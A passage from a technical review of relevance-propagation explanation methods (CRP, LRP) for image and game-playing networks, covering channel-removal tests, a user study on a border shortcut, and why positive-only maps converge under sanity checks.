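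Dreyer and colleagues checked the context scores for four networks by replacing the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and recording how much each channel's relevance changed. The table compares this background sensitivity with the context scores from different maps.

| Map used for the context score | Correlation with background sensitivity (%) | Typical error in the four networks (percentage points) |
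|---|---|---|
| L-CRP map at the pixels | 69.4 | 15.7 to 19.8 |
| LRP relevance in the hidden layer | 66.8 | 16.9 to 21.9 |
| Activation grid | 65.1 | 35.5 to 47.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 24.7 | 23.1 to 27.8 |

Tracing relevance to the pixels worked only slightly better than stopping in the hidden layer. Activation grids ranked the channels almost as well, but greatly overestimated how much the channels used the background, because a channel for giraffe skin, for example, is active on every giraffe in the picture, not only the one in the box. The check also depends partly on the method it tests, because it measures changes in relevance rather than in the network's output.

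Other tests measured changes in the network's output. YOLOv6 detected a frisbee in a photograph with a dog, and the maps showed that dog channels had contributed. When Dreyer and colleagues removed the dog by filling in the background, the network no longer detected the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels instead lowered the frisbee's score by about 6 percent in photographs with a dog and had no significant effect in those without one. So dogs influence the detection of frisbees, but the effect of these channels is modest. The lost detection comes from a single photograph, where even a small drop may have pushed the score below the detection threshold.

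Surfboard detection similarly depended on channels for people. Switching off those channels affected the detection of surfboards more than switching off surfboard channels affected the detection of people. A likely reason is that 97 percent of surfboards in the training data appear with a person, but only 5 percent of people appear with a surfboard.

### Game-playing agents and weather data

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding it for the results of its actions. Beylier and colleagues used their per-object relevance totals to track what such agents relied on during training. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60 percent of the relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20 percent for agents trained with A2C and PPO.

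They then recoloured the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score at some stages of training, whereas the other two kinds played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks did not measurably affect any of them. In a version of Pong with two balls, agents given a choice most often chose the ball with more relevance, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Some agents even kept playing a ball that brought no reward, as their relevance profiles had suggested.

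These are some of the best-tested findings in this literature, but they reveal little about individual neurons. Beylier and colleagues named the objects on the screen but not the neurons. They also started each neuron's map from a value of 1, so the weighted maps add up to the ordinary LRP map minus the contribution of the neurons that make up the last 10 percent of the relevance. Ordinary LRP would probably have given nearly the same profiles. The main results also held with gradients and with a method that perturbs the input.

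Radke, Baehr and Rautenhaus (2026), in *Improving on the explanation of patterns learned by artificial neural networks*, applied CRP to a network that detects tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. Earlier studies had found the large patterns in ordinary LRP maps hard to interpret. For atmospheric rivers, CRP separated out the known bands of moisture and strong winds, and also surrounding regions of dry air that no one had reported before. It is physically plausible that the network uses dry air, since the air becomes dry at the edge of a moist band. This is still a hypothesis, because the conference abstract contains no measurements and no test in which they changed the surrounding air.

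### A test with 125 readers

In all of these cases, the people reading the maps were researchers who knew the method. Achtibat and colleagues also recruited 125 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to test whether non-experts can use the explanations.

The study fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks on ImageNet photographs. In the first network's training set, photographs from 30 classes had a thick black border, so the network learned to use the border as a shortcut. In the second network's training set, every photograph had the border, so it carried no information about the class. All the test photographs had a border. Cropping it out lowered the class score by an average of 31.2 percent in the first network and 0.3 percent in the second, so for every photograph it was known whether the network used the border.

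Each participant saw explanations from one of five methods, with 25 people per method. The methods included LRP, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by covering parts of the image in many combinations. Participants looked at 14 photographs, seven from each network, and said whether the border had influenced the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations.

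| Method | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Clarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax examples | 80.9 ± 3.4 | 76.1 ± 1.7 | 64.1 ± 1.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7 ± 3.4 | 70.5 ± 1.8 | 64.9 ± 1.9 |
| SHAP | 58.3 ± 2.7 | 74.2 ± 1.6 | 67.7 ± 1.8 |
| LRP | 56.6 ± 2.9 | 74.3 ± 1.3 | 71.8 ± 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7 ± 1.9 | 77.0 ± 1.6 | 70.7 ± 1.6 |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, so participants learned almost nothing from Integrated Gradients, yet that group was the most confident. The CRP group was by far the most accurate but gave the lowest ratings for clarity, perhaps because they had much more to look at. LRP barely helped people with this task when they saw the relevance as a single heatmap, even though CRP divides up the same relevance.

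People were better at recognising the border's influence than at ruling it out. With CRP, they were right in 89.1 percent of the cases where the border mattered and in 72.6 percent of those where it didn't. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9 and 52.6 percent, so this group wrongly judged that the border mattered in almost half of the cases where it didn't. Some of these mistakes were due to the heatmaps. Achtibat and colleagues noticed that some heatmaps put a lot of relevance on the border even for the network that didn't use it.

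CRP's advantage over Grad-CAM in accuracy is about 17 percentage points, roughly three and a half times its standard error. Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose the group size so that the differences in accuracy would be significant. If they did this after seeing some of the results, the reported p-values are too small, but a gap of this size would probably remain.

The cause of the gap is less clear. The other groups saw one heatmap per photograph. The CRP group saw the four most relevant channels of one layer, each with its own heatmap, a masked version of the photograph, masked example images and a text label. A program called MILAN wrote the first version of the labels, and the researchers, who knew the right answer, refined them where they thought it necessary. If a label mentioned a border or a frame, a participant could have answered correctly without looking at the maps.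 Separating these effects would require groups that saw only the labels, only the examples or only the maps. The existing result supports only the combination of all these materials, including the refined labels.

The participants also knew which artefact to look for, which Achtibat and colleagues list as a limitation. Recognising a black border when someone asks about it is much easier than noticing an unexpected feature. A border is also easy to describe and always in the same place. Real explanations can be much less clear, and Achtibat and colleagues struggled to read several in their supplement. For a photograph of a lampshade, they couldn't tell whether three of the five leading channels responded to the texture of the shade or to its lower edge. For a grey catbird, two channels might have related to particular kinds of birds' heads, but they couldn't be sure because the examples were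 all birds.

### Looking for artefacts nobody has named

Someone who doesn't know what to look for may have to inspect thousands of maps, since an artefact may appear in only some of the photographs. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) automates part of this work. It computes an LRP or CRP map for every image, compares each pair of maps, and clusters the similar ones. A person then decides what the maps in each cluster have in common. The method can also use relevances from a hidden layer, which helps when two features overlap in the image, such as an object's shape and colour.

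Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show a case where SpRAy works well. In a set of handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. SpRAy split the maps of the zeros into two clear clusters, one for images the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. A person interprets each cluster as a whole, so they will mislabel many images if a cluster is mixed.

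In their main experiments, which were harder, they compared five methods for correcting a classifier that relies on a misleading feature, with little data and a very strong link between the feature and the class. Four of the methods need to know which images contain the feature, so Delzer and Bender ran each once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They found that SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or when one group was very small. The small groups matter most because they contain the images that break the link between the misleading feature and the class. With only a handful of these images, there may be too few similar maps to form a cluster.

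Methods that use explanations generally corrected the classifiers better than those that don't. This supports relevance maps only indirectly, because the most consistent method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, doesn't use them. It adds training images that have been changed just enough to flip the network's prediction, and it doesn't use group labels. Another method, P-ClArC, removes the direction in a hidden layer that corresponds to the misleading feature. It does this for every class, which could harm classes that use the feature legitimately, as deleting channel 361 could.

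## Relevance compared with the effect of removing a unit or an input

A channel's relevance score and its relevance map need separate tests. When channel 274 has a high relevance for "dog", most readers conclude that the dog score depended on that channel, which can be tested by changing the channel and recording the class score. When the channel's map marks the ears, they conclude that the ears activated the channel, which can be tested by changing the pixels and recording the channel's activation. Most published tests measure only the effect on the class score.

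### Switching off channels in VGG-16

Achtibat and colleagues ran such a test on 250 randomly drawn ImageNet photographs, including only those that the network classified with a probability above 50 percent. For each photograph, they ranked a layer's channels by their total relevance for the explained class. Starting with the top-ranked channel, they set one more channel's activations to zero at each step and recomputed the output.

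About 300 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 play no part in an average prediction. The table compares how many channels hold a given share of the positive relevance with how many must be switched off to lower the network's confidence by the same percentage.

| Percentage | Channels holding this share of relevance | Channels to switch off for this drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|
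| 85 | 58 | 14 |
| 90 | 74 | 16 |
| 95 | 100 | 20 |

They also removed channels from the bottom of the ranking, starting with those that have negative relevance. Removing these usually raises the confidence. The confidence fell below 15 percent of its starting value only when they removed the last four channels. The ranking therefore separates channels that support the prediction from channels that don't.

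The ranking was compared only with its reverse, so this test is fairly easy to pass. Switching channels off in random order would have shown how much of the drop comes from damaging the layer at all, and switching them off in order of activation would have shown whether relevance gives a better ranking than activation alone. A channel that is inactive on a photograph has zero relevance, and switching it off changes nothing. Any score that is zero for inactive channels, including the activation itself, would rank these channels correctly.

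The result also shows little about how LRP differs from gradients. A channel's relevance depends only on the layers above it, and for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 these are mainly the fully connected layers, where the usual composite applies the epsilon rule. With a very small ε, this rule is practically the same as multiplying each activation by its gradient, so ranking channels by that simpler calculation would have given nearly the same curve. The positive-only rule affects rankings only in lower layers. In the first layer and a middle layer, the confidence fell more slowly. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that this is because many classes share simple features such as edges and some channels can replace others.

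### Why 14 channels can do the work of 58

The two columns of the table measure different things, though Achtibat and colleagues conclude from them that even fewer channels are responsible for a prediction than the relevances suggest. Suppose the positive relevances add up to 10 and the negative ones to −6, for a class score of 4. If nothing else changes, removing channels that hold 4 of the 10 positive units, or 40 percent of the positive relevance, brings the score to zero.

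If the confidence is a probability, it also doesn't change in proportion to the score. With two classes, a class has a probability of 98 percent when its score is 4 above the other's, and 12 percent when its score is 2 below. Removing channels can therefore cause most of the drop in confidence while taking away only a moderate part of the score.

Conservation ensures only that the channels' relevance shares add up to the output, though Achtibat and colleagues write that it ensures a channel's relevance corresponds to its impact on the prediction. The removal test supports ranking channels by relevance, but it gives no reason to expect that switching off a channel with 5 percent of the relevance would lower the confidence by 5 percent.

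The test is also a poor guide to individual channels because it removes them cumulatively. Achtibat and colleagues cite it as evidence that channel 350, which responds to vehicles and coarse patterns, did not contribute significantly to the model's output for a photograph of an ambulance, where it ranked 27th. The published curves don't include that channel's layer. If that layer behaves like the one above, where removing 20 channels lowers average confidence by 95 percent, removing the 27th channel after the first 26 could hardly have a visible effect.

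Two smaller experiments show that removing highly relevant channels can have very different effects. As described earlier, switching off the 20 channels with the most relevance in the safe's watermark was not decisive. Achtibat and colleagues did the same for the man labelled "swimming trunks", using the 20 channels with the most relevance on his skin. The confidence fell quickly, which supports their suspicion that the network recognises swimming trunks by bare skin. They chose the channels the same way in both cases, so only switching them off showed which feature the prediction depended on.

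### Layers that shortcuts bypass

In VGG-16, everything that reaches the output passes through every layer. In a ResNet, each block has a shortcut that carries the block's input past a few convolutional layers and adds it to their output. At the addition, LRP divides the relevance in proportion to the two contributions. If the shortcut contributes 9 and the convolutional layers contribute 1, the convolutional layers get a tenth of the relevance. The total relevance across the parallel paths is therefore conserved, but a single layer may receive very little of it.

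Achtibat and colleagues compared the relevance of layers in a ResNet34 with the effect of switching off their channels. Most layers received less than 7 percent of the total relevance, but the second convolution in the first block of the third stage received about 52 percent. Switching off channels in that layer strongly reduced the network's confidence. A layer a few blocks later received about 0.6 percent, and the mean confidence was still above 80 percent after they had switched off every channel in it.

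Relevance therefore distinguished an important layer from an unimportant one. It may still have understated the unimportant layer's effect, since a confidence "above 80 percent" is consistent with a loss much greater than 0.6 percent.

A channel can therefore rank first in its layer and still hardly matter. If a layer receives 0.6 percent of the total relevance, a channel with a fifth of that share has only 0.12 percent of the total. This problem does not affect the Northern Flicker channels in the previous section, which came from the layer that receives 52 percent.

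### Relevance against gradients and activations

Dreyer and colleagues made the comparison missing from the VGG-16 test. They used six scores to rank the channels in several layers of two segmentation networks (UNet and DeepLabV3+) and two detection networks (YOLOv5 and YOLOv6). For 100 randomly chosen predictions, they switched off channels from the top of each ranking and recorded the change in the class score, using the chosen box for detection and the mean over the predicted outline for segmentation. The table gives the average area between each resulting curve and its starting level, so a higher number means the score fell faster.

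| Ranking | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 4.54 | 3.25 | 2.43 | 1.42 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 4.51 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 1.34 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | 4.24 | 2.52 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.41 | 3.79 | 1.81 | 1.11 |
| Gradient | 4.45 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| Activation | 2.83 | 2.10 | 1.49 | 0.82 |

Activation came last in every network. This is good evidence that a strongly active channel need not matter to a given prediction, although this is easy to show on these tasks. A street scene contains many objects, and a channel for cars is active whichever one is being explained, even a pedestrian. The gap might be smaller for photographs of one object.

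The case for LRP over gradients is weaker. The epsilon rule did best in three of the four networks, but on UNet it beat the plain gradient by only 2 percent. On DeepLabV3+, both gradient methods beat every version of LRP by a clear margin. The positive-only rule, which the standard CRP examples use in most convolutional layers, did worse than the gradient in both segmentation networks.

They also ran the test in reverse, starting with every channel in the layer at zero and restoring the channels one at a time from the top of the ranking down. A good ranking should now make the score rise quickly. Activation again came last everywhere, and Grad-CAM again did best on DeepLabV3+. On YOLOv6, however, the epsilon rule dropped from first place to third (1.42), behind the gamma rule (1.72) and the positive-only rule (1.66). So for the same network and the same relevances, the best rule depended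 on whether the test removed or restored channels.

A ranking that does well in these tests may still be hard to use. Dreyer and colleagues measured how much the channels' scores vary between predictions of the same class, which they treat as a sign of noise. In YOLOv6, the variation was 0.94 for the epsilon rule, 0.57 for the gamma rule and 0.40 for the positive-only rule. They consider the gamma rule a good compromise in most of their experiments.

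### Why division and removal can disagree

LRP divides a single output among its sources, while removal compares two outputs. These can differ even in a tiny network where nothing is noisy. Take

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

with a = b = 1. The two terms are 2 and 1, so y is 1. If either input becomes 0, the terms are 1 and 0, and y is still 1. If both become 0, y is 0. Either input is enough by itself, as when two channels both detect fur and later layers need only one of them.

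The basic rule gives the first term a relevance of 2, which splits into 1 for each input. The second term has a relevance of −1. Its contributions are 1 from each input and −1 from the constant, so each input gets −1 and the constant gets 1. Each input's scores sum to 0, and the constant receives all of the output's relevance. The positive-only rule gives the second term no relevance because that term lowers the output. It passes the relevance of 1 to the first term, which gives each input 0.5.

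In the opposite case, y = ReLU(a + b − 1), the output at a = b = 1 is again 1, but removing either input reduces it to 0.

| Function at a = b = 1 | Output | After removing one input | After removing both | Basic rule | Positive-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Both functions output 1, but the effects of removing one input at a time add up to 0 in the first and 2 in the second. Input scores that always add up to the output therefore can't always equal these effects. The positive-only rule gives the same scores for both functions, so they don't distinguish the two. The basic rule matches the effects of single removals here, but only by assigning the remainder to the constant, which no map shows.

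The basic rule doesn't always match the effect of a single removal either. In the network y = ReLU(a − 2b) from the section on example images, image C had a = 4 and b = 1.9, which gives an output of 0.2. Removing a lowers the output by 0.2. The positive-only rule matches this by assigning 0.2 to a, while the basic rule assigns it 4. Removing b raises the output by 3.8. The basic rule matches this by assigning −3.8 to b, while the positive-only rule assigns it zero. Which rule predicts the effect better depends on whether the removed unit supports or opposes the output.

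Redundancy also explains why it is useful to test both removing and restoring channels. When either of two channels is enough to produce the output, the output remains after the first is removed, and restoring one to a layer with all channels removed recovers it completely. When both are necessary, removing one eliminates the output, and restoring only one has no effect. Removal therefore favours rankings that place necessary channels early, while restoration favours those that place sufficient channels early.

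Trained networks probably contain many redundant channels. Achtibat and colleagues mention that dropout, a training method that switches off random units, may encourage a network to encode similar features more than once. If two channels for fur have high relevance and switching off one has no effect, their relevance may still be informative. Testing this requires switching off both channels.

### What replaces the part that was removed

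A test that removes a unit or an input has to put another value in its place. Covering a dog's head with a grey square hides the head, but it also adds four sharp edges, and the training data probably contained no dogs with grey squares for heads. A drop in the dog score may therefore come from the missing head or from the added square. Higgs and colleagues list inputs unlike those in the data, and the choice of baseline, among the factors that can distort the size or sign of an explanation.

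The same objection applies to switching off channels inside the network. Switching off a single channel may be harmless, because zero is a common activation after a ReLU. But switching off the 20 most relevant channels while the rest of the layer stays fully active probably produces a combination of activations that no photograph would. Switching off the whole layer and restoring its channels one by one produces even less natural combinations. Later layers can react to such combinations in ways unrelated to how they process normal photographs.

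Zero can also be a misleading baseline for a channel that is never inactive. Suppose a channel's activation is between 4.9 and 5.1 on every photograph, and later layers use it as a constant. Setting it to zero may ruin every prediction, while setting it to its average of 5 would change almost nothing. The basic rule gives this channel a large relevance too, because it also measures contributions from zero. Relevance and removal then agree, even though the channel barely helps distinguish one photograph from another. Some of the agreement in the tests above may therefore come from the shared baseline of zero.

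One remedy is to substitute values from real data, such as the channel's average or its activations on another photograph, as the band-aid experiments in the previous section did. These replacements are also imperfect, since a patch of skin from another photograph may not fit its surroundings. But a result that holds for several replacements is less likely to depend on any one of them.

### Whether the marked pixels drive the unit

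The tests so far measure how channels affect the output. A unit map is meant to show which pixels produced the unit's activation, and it can mark the wrong pixels even if the channel has a large effect on the class score. To test the map, one could cover the pixels with the highest scores in it, record how far the unit's activation falls, and compare this with the fall from covering the same number of pixels chosen at random or by the enlarged activation grid.

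Neither Achtibat and colleagues nor Dreyer and colleagues seem to have run this test systematically. Achtibat and colleagues came close when they changed the input to patches of uniform colour and recorded the activations of channels 38 and 55, but those channels are in a network's first layer, where the answer can already be read from the weights.

The background test by Dreyer and colleagues in the previous section covers more channels, including some in late layers. Channels whose maps lay mostly on the background tended to be more sensitive to changes in the background, which is encouraging.

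But the test measures changes in a channel's relevance, which also depends on the layers above it. Changing the background alters many other channels, and these can change how much the output depends on this one even if its own activation stays the same. Recording the activation as well would separate the background's effect on the channel from its effect on the rest of the network. The test also only distinguishes the object from its background, so it can't show whether a map correctly marks an eye rather than an ear.

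Redundancy would also complicate a direct test of the maps. Suppose a max-pooling step receives activations of 5 and 4.9 from two stripes and keeps the larger. LRP usually passes all the relevance to the stronger stripe. Covering that stripe lowers the output by only 0.1, because the other stripe's activation takes its place. The map correctly shows which stripe supplied the output, but it doesn't show that the unit would have been nearly as active without that stripe.

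### Tests with known answers

Another approach is to use a task where the inputs that matter are known in advance. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark consists of questions about objects in computer-generated scenes, so the objects each answer depends on are known, and a map scores well if its relevance falls on them. The graph study mentioned earlier also takes this approach, using planted signals.

The correct answer was also known in the black-border study by Achtibat and colleagues. They report that heatmaps occasionally failed this test by marking the border for the network that didn't use it.

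Higgs and colleagues obtained known answers from the Lorenz-63 system, three equations derived from a simplified model of fluid convection that are a standard example of chaos. A small neural network received the system's three variables and predicted their values a short time later, with an average error of less than 1 percent. The researchers could compute from the equations alone how strongly each variable should influence the forecast. They built separate references for gradients, for methods such as LRP that implicitly compare the input with a fixed baseline, and for methods in which the user chooses the baseline.

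They found that these families of methods measure different things, so scoring them all against a single correct explanation would be a mistake. They also found that explanations of the network could differ most from the physical references where its forecasts were best. Those explanations may still have been accurate, because a network can reach the right forecast by a calculation that differs from the physical one, and a faithful explanation should then differ from the physical reference too.

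Benchmarks with planted signals or known objects have a milder form of the same difficulty, because they rely on the assumption that the trained network uses the inputs that determine the correct answer.

These tests all evaluate the relevance of inputs, and none evaluates the relevance of hidden units or the map of a single unit. This is probably because hidden units acquire their functions during training, so nobody knows what the correct relevance or map would be. One could test the arithmetic on a network built by hand, like the small examples here, with units whose function is known, but a method that works on such a network may still fail on a trained one.

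### Inputs that carry no signal

Sometimes an input matters to a unit even though it contains no trace of what the unit detects. Suppose a unit detects a bright mark on a wall. One input, x₁, is the brightness at the mark, which is the sum of the mark itself (the signal) and the lighting (the noise). The other, x₂, is the brightness of the bare wall beside it, which is the lighting alone. The unit computes

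ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = ReLU((signal + noise) − noise)

so the lighting cancels. If the mark adds 1 and the lighting adds 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the activation is 1. In brighter light, they might be 10 and 9, and the activation is still 1.

The basic rule assigns the inputs relevances of 4 and −3 in the first case and 10 and −9 in the second. The bare wall gets a large relevance, which grows with the lighting, although its brightness is unrelated to whether there is a mark. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. It doesn't predict the signal by itself, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another input, so training tends to give it a nonzero weight.

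The objection is that people use relevance maps to locate the relevant feature. Someone who sees strong relevance on the bare wall may look for a feature there and find nothing. The mistake could be more serious in science, where researchers hope to learn about the data from the map. For example, the dry air that CRP identified around atmospheric rivers might itself be a sign of these rivers, or the network might use it only for comparison with the moisture in the band.

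The usual reply is that the map describes the computation, not the data. The unit does use x₂, since its activation would rise from 1 to 4 if the bare wall were black, and the relevance of −3 correctly reflects this. The positive-only rule assigns the inputs relevances of 1 and 0 in both kinds of light. Its map looks more sensible because it marks only where the signal is, but it omits x₂, on which the unit depends.

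The reply seems right for explaining a unit, but it also limits what a unit map can establish, because "these pixels affected the activation" is a weaker claim than "these pixels contain what the unit detects". The negative sign on x₂ helps somewhat to distinguish the two, but it disappears when the unit counts against a class. The class-conditional map then reverses the signs, and the bare wall appears in red as evidence for the class. Finding out whether x₂ carries any signal requires comparing it with the unit's activation over many photographs. In this example, the two would be unrelated.

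## How much of a map comes from the rule and not the unit

Two channels can have similar maps because they respond to the same pixels, or because the propagation rule gives nearly every channel in the layer a similar map. The second possibility is probably the most serious objection to LRP maps. It applies mainly to the positive-only rule, which the usual CRP composite uses in almost all convolutional layers.

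### Why positive-only maps become alike

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) base their argument in *When Explanations Lie* on the linearity of LRP. For a given photograph, each propagation step multiplies one layer's relevances by a fixed matrix. Each column of the matrix lists how one neuron's relevance divides among the neurons below. Propagating through several layers means multiplying by several such matrices in turn.

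Under the positive-only rule, no share is negative. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The explanation of the first neuron starts with relevances of (1, 0), which become (0.6, 0.4) one layer down. In the next layer, the first neuron receives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 and the second receives 0.48. A third layer gives (0.504, 0.496). The explanation of the second neuron starts with (0, 1) and ends with (0.496, 0.504). Each layer shrinks the gap between the two scores to a fifth of its size, and after three layers it is too small to see on a heatmap.

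Larger networks behave similarly because a neuron's map is a weighted average of the maps of the neurons that feed it, and under the positive-only rule the weights are never negative. Two neurons with the same inputs average the same maps in different proportions, so their maps differ less than the maps they average do. Sixt and colleagues prove that, as the number of layers grows, the product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same column. The starting relevances then affect only the overall scale and sign of the map.

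The proof assumes that the matrices converge to a limit where no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two columns of non-negative shares are orthogonal when their neurons have no inputs in common. This is rare in fully connected layers, but distant neurons in a convolutional layer share no inputs, so convolutional layers converge more slowly.

A theorem about infinitely many layers doesn't show how close sixteen layers come to rank one, so Sixt and colleagues also simulated chains of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. The non-negative chains reached rank one, up to rounding error, after seven matrices. However, the simulation reduced each filter to a single pixel, so it left out the effect of position.

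Similar maps can be correct. If the shares in the example are also the network's weights, the two deep neurons compute 0.504x₁ + 0.496x₂ and 0.496x₁ + 0.504x₂, so their maps should look alike. Similar maps are misleading when negative weights distinguish the units, because the positive-only rule discards those weights. The bird classifier's channels 38 and 55 both have large positive weights for green and differ mainly in whether red or blue suppresses them. On a plain green patch, the positive-only rule would attribute both channels' activations to green.

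### Measurements by rule and network

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on small CIFAR-10 images, using 200 images for each. They replaced the final layer's relevances with random numbers and propagated them down, then repeated this with different random numbers. They calculated the cosine similarity between the two results at every layer. A value of 1 means that the starting relevances no longer affect the pattern. In the two-neuron example, the similarity is 0.92 after one layer and 0.9999 after three.

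| Rule | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | No convergence | No convergence |
| Positive-only | Fast convergence | Fast convergence |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Convergence | Convergence |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Weaker convergence | Considerable convergence |
| Composite of basic and alpha-beta rules | Convergence begins in the convolutional layers | Convergence across the whole image |

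Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity under the positive-only rule exceeded 0.999999. The composite did worse on ResNet-50 because that network's last convolutional layers work on a 7-by-7 grid, where a few 3-by-3 filters are enough to mix relevance across all positions.

The effect is also visible without random numbers. For a photograph classified by VGG-16, the positive-only rule produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". When both maps were scaled from 0 to 1, their absolute differences added up to 0.000371.

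DeepLIFT, a related method that measures contributions relative to a reference image, did not converge. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, the altered method converged, which is good evidence that the handling of signs causes the problem, rather than depth alone.

### What this means for comparing two channels

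These tests start at the final layer, whereas a unit map starts lower down, so its relevance passes through fewer layers. The receptive field also limits the rule's effect. If a neuron's field is 5 by 5 pixels, no rule can place relevance more than two pixels from the field's centre, horizontally or vertically.

In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues calculated the similarity separately at each position. A value near 1 means that relevance divides among the channels at that position in the same proportions, regardless of the relevance passed down from later layers. The amount of relevance can still differ between positions, so two channels that are active in different parts of a photograph will have different maps. Where both are active, their maps may show the same edges and textures.

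Gibaru and Nyiri provide some evidence that different channels' maps still highlight different locations. They applied the positive-only rule to VGG-16 on 200 photographs of cats and dogs, with annotations marking the head and body. The head received a median of 51 percent of the pixel relevance. The ten channels in the last convolutional layer that carried the most relevance from the head drew a median of 76 percent of their relevance from it. If all the channels' maps had converged, the two percentages would be about the same. Typically, only three of the ten leading channels for the head were also among the ten for the body.

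Part of the gap arises because the channels were chosen by their relevance on the head, and enlarged activation grids might have separated the head from the body just as well. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the rough location shown in a channel's map than for the map's fine detail.

The usual composite does little to preserve that detail, because below a convolutional channel it uses the positive-only rule in every layer except the first. The first layer uses the flat rule, so two first-layer channels with equal relevance at the same position get identical maps.

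To test how much of a map's detail comes from the channel, one could move channel A's starting relevances to the same positions in channel B and propagate them again. If the map barely changes, channel A determined only its rough layout, and the detail came from the lower layers and the rule. Without this control, a difference between two smooth maps is more informative than a similarity, because the positive-only rule tends to remove differences.

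Convergence can also affect rankings of channels by their relevance to a class. By the time relevance reaches an early layer, it has passed through many positive-only layers, so different classes may produce nearly the same ranking. This objection doesn't apply to the opposite signs of the button channels for "laptop" and "remote control", because those channels are in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has only pooling and fully connected layers above it.

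### Randomising the network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a test that doesn't depend on LRP's arithmetic. It replaces some of a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the maps from before and after. One version randomises the layers cumulatively, starting at the output, and another randomises only one layer. If the maps hardly change, they probably don't reflect what the network learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a companion test, which compares maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

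Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back, did badly because its maps barely changed whichever layer Adebayo and colleagues randomised. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed a bug in the original code that kept both methods' maps identical for early layers, so the published results overstate the problem for those layers.

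Sixt and colleagues extended the test to LRP, comparing maps by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. On VGG-16, SSIM stayed close to 1 for the methods that had converged, even after randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes only reversed the sign of the positive-only map, as expected from the rank-one argument.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that DeepLIFT and all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified react to randomisation. But a map can react and still show the outline of the photograph. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), gradient times input still showed a bird whichever layer of VGG-19 the researchers randomised. Because this method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, the photograph can show through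 even when the gradient is meaningless. The basic rule is nearly the same method, so it has this weakness too.

### The reply to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a good map can score badly on this test. Five of these researchers also co-wrote the original LRP paper.

A method that returned new noise every time would appear highly sensitive to the network's weights and get an almost perfect score, because two unrelated noise images have an SSIM close to zero. Gradients in deep networks behave partly like noise, which gives gradient methods an unfair advantage.

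They also argue that part of the map should stay the same when the upper layers are randomised. In one experiment, they left VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomised the layers above. The LRP maps still marked faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still gave little relevance to a lake and some grass. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of the lake, the layers above can't respond to it either.

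Strongly active channels also tend to remain influential under random weights. If one group of channels is at least three times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has, by the paper's formula, at most about a 10 percent chance of making the larger positive contribution to a randomised neuron. If the weaker group has nine times as many channels, the limit rises to 25 percent.

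When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, because most of the signal bypassed that layer through the shortcut connection. A faithful map should therefore stay mostly the same too.

A final test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs measured how far the network's confidence fell when the 30 highest-scoring patches in each were replaced by blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

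This reply shows that the randomisation test shouldn't be used to rank methods, and that maps can legitimately stay somewhat similar after randomisation. Binder and colleagues still accept the test for checking whether randomisation changes a map at all.

The reply doesn't apply to the rank-one argument, which doesn't depend on randomised weights. Sixt and colleagues kept the network and photograph fixed, changed only the class, and still got nearly the same map. Both classes may well depend on the same strongly active regions, but a trained network must use those regions differently to tell the classes apart. The covering test can't detect this failure either if most photographs contain one main object, because a map that marks the object regardless of the class would still score well.

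*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets such maps as representing the information the network used rather than a score for each input. If so, a map could show a recognisable pattern even though the sizes of its scores meant little.

### Noisy specific maps and smooth unspecific ones

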